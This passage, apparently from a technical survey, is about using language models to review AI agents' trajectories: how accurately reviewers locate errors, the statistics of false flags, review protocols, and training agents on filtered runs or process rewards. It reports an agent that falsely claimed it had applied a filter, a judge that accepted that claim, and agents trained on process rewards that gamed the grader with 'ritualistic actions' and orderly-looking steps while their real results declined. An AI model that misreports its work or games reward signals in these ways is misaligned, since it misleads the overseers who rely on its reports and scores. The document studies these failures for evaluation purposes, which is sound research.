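| Is that subgoal possible in this environment? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
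| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model comes close to human reviewers in identifying what the agent was doing and whether it finished, but it is much weaker at recognizing when the agent was pursuing an infeasible subgoal. People judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, and the model did so in 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, the model did so in 9.7%, so reasoning made it less likely to judge a subgoal infeasible.

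Models review most reliably when they are asked narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on users' personal preferences, an automated judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria. However, only one person labeled each run, so the study cannot show how often two people would have agreed.

### Locating errors in TRAIL

TRAIL tests whether a model can find the errors in an agent's run. Its logs come from an agent that answers research questions and another that repairs code. Deshpande and colleagues provoked extra faults in the coding agent by limiting its output length and forcing it to explore.

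The annotators found 841 errors in the 148 runs, and 144 of the runs had at least one. They sorted the errors into more than 20 types under three headings: reasoning, such as inventing a tool's result; system execution, such as a failed connection to a service; and planning and coordination, such as losing earlier context. Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of the total.

A reviewer has to name both the place and the type of each error. The best model in the original study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18.3% of the time on research runs and 5.0% on coding runs, which the paper combines into a score of 11%. Madvil and colleagues later compared one-pass and step-by-step review with the same model:

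| Reviewer | Research: place | Research: place and type | Coding: place | Coding: place and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Splitting the log produces a large gain, but part of it may come from sparing the model the task of copying step identifiers. In one pass, the model has to copy the right identifier from a log that averages hundreds of thousands of tokens. In step-by-step review, the software already tracks which step the model is reviewing. In one pass, GPT-5.4 was much better at naming the types of error in a coding run (an F1 of 0.50) than at locating them.

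Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged steps that annotators had also marked, so it does not measure how many errors the reviewer missed. Flagging steps at random would score about 29%, because 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 recorded operations contain an error.

The labels are also inconsistent. In one run, an agent repeatedly sent a malformed command to scroll down a page. The annotators blamed the same mistake on the tool call at steps 4 and 5 but on the model's message at steps 6 and 7. A reviewer can therefore lose points for finding the right step but blaming the message where the annotators blamed the tool call, or the reverse.

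An older model with little information did worse than a fixed guess. Naagarajan and Streif gave GPT-4o only the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL runs, and it never picked the labeled step exactly. Always choosing the middle step matched the label in 10% of the research runs and 3% of the coding runs.

### Errors that reviewers tend to make

Automated reviewers miss more in long logs. In the original TRAIL tests, accuracy fell as the input grew, with a correlation of −0.38 between input length and accuracy in locating the error. Early errors are especially hard to find, which is a serious weakness because decisive errors often come early. *TrajAudit* (2026), an automated diagnosis tool for coding agents, found the decisive error in 54% to 57% of runs when it lay near the middle, but in only 19% to 26% when it lay in the first fifth. The live monitor of coding agents also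 missed most failures, and even recent models identified the right step in only about half of the runs in one part of Who&When.

A reviewer may also give the wrong cause. *TrajAudit* sometimes chose the step where the damage became obvious instead of the step where the mistake was made. The report on the financial adviser's month attributed the blank messages to a shortage of context, an explanation nobody had tested. There is little data on how often reviewers invent causes. People who checked 13 violations flagged by AgentPex found no false ones, but that sample is small. If a fifth of all its flags were false, a sample of 13 would still contain no false ones about 5% of the time.

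The agent's own account can mislead a reviewer. In one of Lù and colleagues' cases, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, an agent asked to buy cereal only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. But in the phone study, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 1.6 points. A reviewer can use the agent's account to find relevant steps if it checks each claim against a tool result or screenshot.

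Knowing the outcome changes where reviewers flag errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested this on written solutions to questions rather than agent runs, giving some reviewers the correct answer and others the solution's own wrong answer labeled as certified. The change in their flags is consistent with working backwards from the conclusion, though the experiment does not prove that they did so. The supplied answer also made reviewers better at naming the first wrong step, even after the researchers corrected for lucky guesses. An evaluator can get both a review that the outcome hasn't influenced and this improvement by asking for a review without the grade, saving it, and then asking again with the grade.

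Evidence that reviewers favor models of their own family is mixed at best. Earlier research found this preference in judges of chat answers. In Lù and colleagues' figures for three web benchmarks, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by about 4 percentage points on average. It overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate by 6 points, Qwen2.5-VL's by 11 and Llama 3.3's by less than 1. The judge showed no clear favoritism towards its own model, but the agents made different kinds of mistakes, so the comparison cannot rule out favoritism.

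### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10% of an agent's runs contain a certain fault. A reviewer detects 80% of the faulty runs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 17% of the runs, but only 80 of the 170 flags (47%) are correct. In general:

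share of flags that are correct = sensitivity × fault rate / (sensitivity × fault rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fault rate))

The same reviewer would be right in 89% of its flags if half the runs were faulty, but in only 14% if 2% were, so its flags become less trustworthy as the agent improves. For rare faults, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every case. Raising specificity to 99% would make 90% of the flags correct, while raising sensitivity to 100% would make only 53% correct.

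In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o mini judge given the page's text structure found 70.8% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct. It raised nearly ten flags for every run that had a side effect. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive too many minor alerts may stop acting on them.

An unreliable reviewer can still save time. In the example, a person who read the 170 flagged runs would find 80 of the 100 faulty ones. But an evaluator should not report 17% as the fault rate. If the reviewer's error rates are known, a correction recovers the true figure:

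fault rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

### A protocol for automated review

In the benchmark *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), agents design physical devices, such as a chip that separates light of different wavelengths. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 89 runs, including successful ones, for 14 types of faulty behavior.

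The team withheld the name of the agent's model, its scaffold and its final grade from the reviewer. The reviewer did see the test results the agent received during the run, because it needed them to judge the agent's decisions. For each type of fault, it chose "match", "no match", "insufficient evidence" or "not applicable". A match required direct evidence of a specific mistake, not just a poor result. The reviewer also had to check whether later steps corrected the mistake.

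These rules let the reviewer leave a failure unexplained when it had no obvious cause. In 24 of the runs, an agent tried to reproduce a published device and did not beat its performance. In 21 of these, the reviewer found no fault other than broken instructions. A reviewer that had to explain every disappointing result would probably have found more faults.

Momeni and colleagues did not check the reviewer's verdicts against human labels. The reviewer recorded 73 matches in 1,246 decisions, so even a 1% false alarm rate would account for about 12 of the matches. One match looks doubtful under the team's own definitions. The reviewer recorded an unsupported conclusion when Gemini 4 Argon stated a number too confidently, even though the model immediately tested the number and revised its design.

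The reviewer, an OpenAI model, may also have favored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It found that GPT-6 Astra broke instructions in 9% of its design runs, while Opus 5.5, GLM 5.3 Flash and Muse Wonder did so in 63% to 77% of theirs. GPT-6 Astra may have followed instructions better, since it was the only agent to submit a valid design for every design task. But the tool interfaces could have shown the reviewer which agent produced each run. A second reviewer from another company would help settle the question. *iPrefBench* made a similar check by regrading all its runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

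Repeating the review with the same model is a weaker check. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked one model 40 times for the critical step in each run and took the most common answer, which was right only 29.56% of the time. A few repeats are still useful for showing how much the verdicts vary. Sharma and colleagues scored each run only once and did not measure this variation.

Two people should also label a sample of runs and record their labels before discussing them. Two annotators did this for 204 failed desktop runs in *CUADebug* (2026) and agreed on the exact step at fault in 85.8%, so perfect agreement with an automated reviewer would be an unrealistic target. TRAIL's second readers instead revised existing labels and changed only 5% to 6% of them. That may overstate agreement, because people tend to accept labels that are already there. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work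 with images, three experts labeled 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using exactly the information the judge had.

The sample has to include runs that passed and runs that the reviewer did not flag, because checking only its flags won't show what it missed. Xu and colleagues leave out runs that the agent got right with confidence, which is reasonable when looking for things to improve but can't show how often successful runs contain hidden faults. Test sets can also be selective. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 1,890 of 2,790 research runs but kept only 1,000 with clear evidence and boundaries. A reviewer will probably do worse on ordinary logs than on such a test set.

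Random samples may need to be large. If 10% of runs are faulty, 100 random runs will contain about ten faulty ones. A reviewer that finds eight of those ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Every finding should quote the log and give the step number. A simple program can then confirm that the quotation appears at that step, and a person can check the interpretation in a minute or two. If the reviewer claims that the agent never did something, such as test its last edit, it should list the steps it searched so that someone else can search them again, because no single quotation can support that claim.

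## Whether trajectory reviews make agents better

A review improves an agent only if someone turns its findings into instructions, training data or tests. They then have to measure the agent on new tasks to know whether the change worked. The proposal to restore correct edits that an agent later spoiled was never tested this way. Other ideas have been, and most of the results are positive, but few of them show that reading the trajectory caused the improvement.

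### Lessons from 900 simulated months

Ge and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on their simulated office computers. They set aside 100 of the 1,000 computers for testing and used the retrospective reports on the other 900 to write advice for the agent:

1. From each report, they extracted lessons, warnings, useful habits and common failures.
2. They grouped these items by the occupation of the computer's user.
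3. Within each occupation, a language model merged similar items and counted how often each one came up.
4. A skill-writing tool turned each ranked list into a "skill", a written guide that the agent can consult while it works.

The skill for financial analysts tells the agent to keep one authoritative source for every shared figure and to reopen it just before writing anything that uses the figure. It also says to mark unfinished values with tags such as "TBD" and to search every file for those tags before delivery. These instructions address two problems in the financial adviser's documents: conflicting portfolio weights and a placeholder where the fee disclosure belonged.

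The same agent then worked on each test computer with and without a skill. Its mean score was 61.6% without and 68.6% with, and it did better with the skill on 83 of the 100 computers. The benefit depended on how many runs the skills came from:

| Computers used to write the skills | Test computers on which the skills helped |
|---|---|
| 10 | No overall improvement |
| 100 | 64% |
| 500 | 75% |
| 900 | 83% |

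Ten computers covered few occupations, so the agent often had no suitable skill and may have followed one meant for a different job. Using more computers covered more occupations and also showed more reliably which mistakes were common, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. If covering more occupations matters most, a company whose agents all do the same job might need far fewer than 900 runs.

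The skills also helped on GDPval, a public benchmark of 220 office tasks that took the agent 17 minutes on average. The agent with skills won 105 comparisons and lost 67, with no winner in the other 48. If the skills made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 0.5% of the time. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs supplied the lessons. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus gained less from the same skills. Ge and colleagues suggest that Opus already avoids many of Sonnet's mistakes and that Haiku is worse at following long instructions. Lessons from one model's mistakes may therefore help less when a developer moves to a better model.

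### What the skills experiment leaves open

The skills were based on reports that drew on both the trajectories and the final documents, and the paper includes no comparison with skills written from the final documents alone. Most of the 11 rules it prints from the financial skill concern faults a careful reader could find in finished work, such as stale figures, mislabeled returns and reused version numbers. The baseline agent also had no skill, so general professional advice might have produced some of the gain.

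An experiment with four conditions could settle this:

| Condition | What the writer of the skill sees |
|---|---|
| No skill | Nothing to write |
| General advice | The occupation only |
| Files only | The tasks, final documents and scores |
| Full review | The same material and the trajectories |

One model would write all the skills, at the same length, and the agent would work through the same 100 test months several times in each condition. The difference in mean score between the last two conditions would show what the trajectories add. If the mean scores were 61.6%, 63%, 67% and 68.6%, trajectories would account for 1.6 points of the 7-point gain from the first condition to the last. The experiment should also count faults that the rubric doesn't cover, such as blank messages, because a full review might prevent those without raising the score.

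Claude Opus 4.6 both drafted the rubrics and scored the work, so the gain may partly come from skills that helped the agent match that model's scoring preferences. GDPval has its own official rubrics, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gain, but Opus 4.6 also picked the winners there.

A smaller comparison shows more directly whether guidance removes the faults it targets. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), agents further train language models. The researchers wrote guidance against recurrent failures, then compared 100 runs with it and 100 without. With the guidance, the number of runs that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3, and the number that delivered no final model fell from 4 to 0. The number that relied mostly on synthetic data fell only from 22 to 18, so identifying a fault was not always enough to prevent it.

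### Choosing runs to train on

Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate recorded runs, usually those that passed. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that the model learns to imitate every step, including any pointless searches and invented reasoning that came before a correct patch. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a filter that can keep failed runs if they show useful diagnosis and recovery, and that drops passing runs that relied on leaked answers.

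In an early test of this idea, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025, *AgentDiagnose*) used a language model to score 46,000 training examples from web agents on qualities such as planning, self-checking and the clarity of the task. A small model trained on the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, or 13% of the data, solved 8.7% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark, compared with 7.8% for one trained on all the data. The gain was 0.98 percentage points before rounding, or about eight of WebArena's 812 tasks. They did not train a model on 6,000 random examples, so the gain could have come from using fewer examples rather than better ones.

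Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, included that control. They scored 155,144 passing coding runs with fixed rules. The rules check, for example, whether the agent narrowed its search to fewer files, did what it had just said it would do, and changed its approach after an error. They then fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on different selections of 1,024 runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

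| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest process scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest process scores, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest process scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Training on the lowest-scoring runs made the model worse than it was without training, even though every run had passed. The model solved 14 more of the 500 tasks when trained on the highest-scoring runs than when trained on random ones. Li and colleagues trained the model only once on each selection, so chance could explain a gap of that size. When they removed the comparison of intentions and actions from the score, the share of tasks solved fell to 23.0%, below the share with random selection. They conclude that this comparison is especially important, but the drop could also reflect variation between training runs.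 In preliminary tests, a smaller model showed no stable difference between selections.

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare passing runs without seeing the scores, a check that AgentLens lacked. Five software engineering students judged 900 pairs of runs on the same tasks. In 176 pairs, the preferred run changed with the order in which the two were shown. In the other 724, the students agreed with the process score 78.7% of the time, which suggests that the score reflects differences in quality that people recognize.

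The clearest gains come from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*. They collected about 20,000 runs by several strong models, and a language model graded every turn for relevance, efficiency, use of information and checking. They then trained models of three sizes on 5,000 passing runs, either random or with the best process grades. The average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

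| Model | Random passing runs | Best process grades |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper emphasizes a different measure that counts a run as a success only if its process grade is also high enough. That measure favors models trained to score well with the same grader, so the task score is fairer. The filter ranked runs by grade alone, so it may have picked more runs from the strongest models or on the easiest tasks. Some of the gain could then come from better teacher models.

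Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found almost no benefit from training on the best runs instead of randomly selected ones. The model was too small to solve many tasks, so Han measured its loss, which is lower when the model better predicts the agent's text in unseen runs. With 500 or 1,000 training runs, choosing the best ones lowered the loss by less than 1%. Doubling the number of runs from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by about 13%.

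With 2,000 runs, filtering appeared to help by 3.6%, but only on test runs that the same scoring system rated highly. On randomly chosen test runs, the losses were nearly equal (0.3943 with filtering and 0.3939 without), and on low-scoring runs the filtered model did worse. It had probably become better at predicting the kind of run the filter selects.

In the RSI-Dojo study, filtering by behavior alone gave a higher overall score than filtering by outcome alone (30.66 against 26.13), but it improved the result in 7 of 12 settings, compared with 8 for outcome filtering. A developer could reasonably start by removing the worst passing runs, which takes little effort, and compare the result with a random selection of the same size.

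### Rewarding good steps during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. If only the final result earns a reward, every step of a successful run gets the same credit, including the useless ones. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) argues that long tasks therefore need a reward for each turn as well.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on agents that edit film trailers. One language model graded each step and a different one helped to grade the finished work. The credit for a step combined the two:

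credit = outcome credit + λ × process credit

The weight λ was zero in one version and 0.5 throughout in another. In a third version it started at 0.5, began to fall after 20 of the 50 training updates and reached zero by update 30. "Fine Cut" is the longest of the four editing tasks, on which the untrained agent took 87 turns on average:

| Training | Score on all tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Runs that hit a limit |
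|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Process reward that fades out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

Nearly all of the fading reward's advantage over outcome-only training came from one task, Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the fading reward averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559. Fine Cut runs had the most even mix of good and bad steps, which may be why grading individual steps helped most there.

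### Learning to look orderly

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about the danger of rewarding plausible-looking steps, and the agent with the fixed process reward is an example. It inspected more frames, wrote more self-corrections and made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes. Late in training, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It often gathered evidence until it reached a limit and never delivered the edit. On the task of choosing shots for a trailer, it scored 0.482, down from 0.657 before training.

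Fading out the reward prevented most of this damage. But Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing where the version with a fixed reward went wrong, and another task might need a different schedule.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, tried to limit the risk through the size of the reward. A coding agent's run earns +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails. Each stage of the work, such as finding the bug, adds or subtracts a smaller amount depending on whether it met its goal:

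| | Stage met its goal | Stage missed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Run passed | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Run failed | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |

A step in a failed run can never get a higher reward than a step in a successful one. But if every attempt at a task fails, only the stage rewards distinguish the attempts, and a language model decides some of those. The agent learned to get high scores from this model through what Wang and colleagues call "ritualistic actions", such as printing text to the screen or running the same harmless command again. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model.

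Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such actions, enforced by fixed rules. After the same amount of training, the agent solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the penalty and 49.4% without it. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so training with the flawed reward still produced some improvement. The penalty almost eliminated the tricks on its list, but this result doesn't show whether the agent used tricks that weren't on the list.

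*HIPIF* (2026) is more cautious and penalizes only steps that feedback from the environment clearly shows to be wrong. An agent therefore gets no extra reward for adding a check that only looks careful.

Filtering recorded runs carries less of this risk, because the agents that produced them had not been trained to raise the score. The risk returns if a developer repeatedly trains on the best-scoring runs and then scores the new agent's runs to select the next training data. In either case, once an agent has trained on a process score, a rise in that score is weak evidence of better work. The developer needs to check the results separately and have people read some of the new runs.

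### Choosing a smaller set of tests

Trajectories can also make it cheaper to test whether a change to an agent has helped. Running all of SWE-bench Verified after every change is expensive, so developers often run a random sample. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more representative sample in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*.

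They first group tasks by how many earlier runs passed them. They then remove words that reveal the result, such as "tests passed", from the trajectories and convert each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. From each group, they pick the tasks whose vectors lie closest to the center. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when a sample of 10% estimates the pass rate on the full set:

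| How the sample was chosen | After a change of model or settings | After a change of agent software |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| At random within groups with the same number of passes | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| By trajectory within those groups | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The method uses about 90% fewer tokens than a full run, but so does any other 10% sample. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the record of earlier passes, which doesn't require trajectories. The trajectories improve accuracy a little more and reduce the risk of a large error from an unlucky draw. After a change of model or settings, the largest error using trajectories was 8.6 points, while one in twenty random draws from the same groups had a largest error of at least 15.9 points. With samples of 20% or 30%, the gain in typical accuracy disappeared for changes of agent software.

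An error of four points is acceptable for catching a serious failure early, but a developer still has to run many more tasks to tell whether the pass rate has dropped from 70% to 68%.

### When a review repays its cost

A review pays for itself through the failures it prevents in later runs:

runs needed to break even = cost of the review and repair / (drop in failure rate × cost of one failure)

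Suppose a review and repair cost $400 and lower the failure rate from 10% to 8%. If each failure costs $50, the repair saves an average of $1 per run and pays for itself after 400 runs. If each failure costs $1,000, it pays for itself after 20 runs. A one-off job has no later runs to recover the cost, so thoroughly checking the result is usually a better use of the money, unless the steps themselves could do harm.

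The cost of reviewing trajectories varies widely. Wu and colleagues report that grading every turn added about 21% to the input tokens of the original runs. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would cost about $2,750 to score 38,382 runs, or seven cents each, while their fixed rules could score all 258,134 runs in the collection for at most about 20 cents. In their experiment, the more expensive selection method led to only four more solved tasks out of 500.

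Producing runs just to learn from them takes much more resources than reviewing existing ones. The 900 office simulations took about 7,700 hours of agent time. A company that already uses an agent has logs, so it only needs to review them and make repairs. It can check all the logs with simple rules, have people read a sample that includes unflagged runs, and start with the faults that do the most damage in total. It should then test each repair on tasks other than those that revealed the fault. If the failure rate on those tasks stays the same, the repair hasn't helped, even if the diagnosis was convincing.
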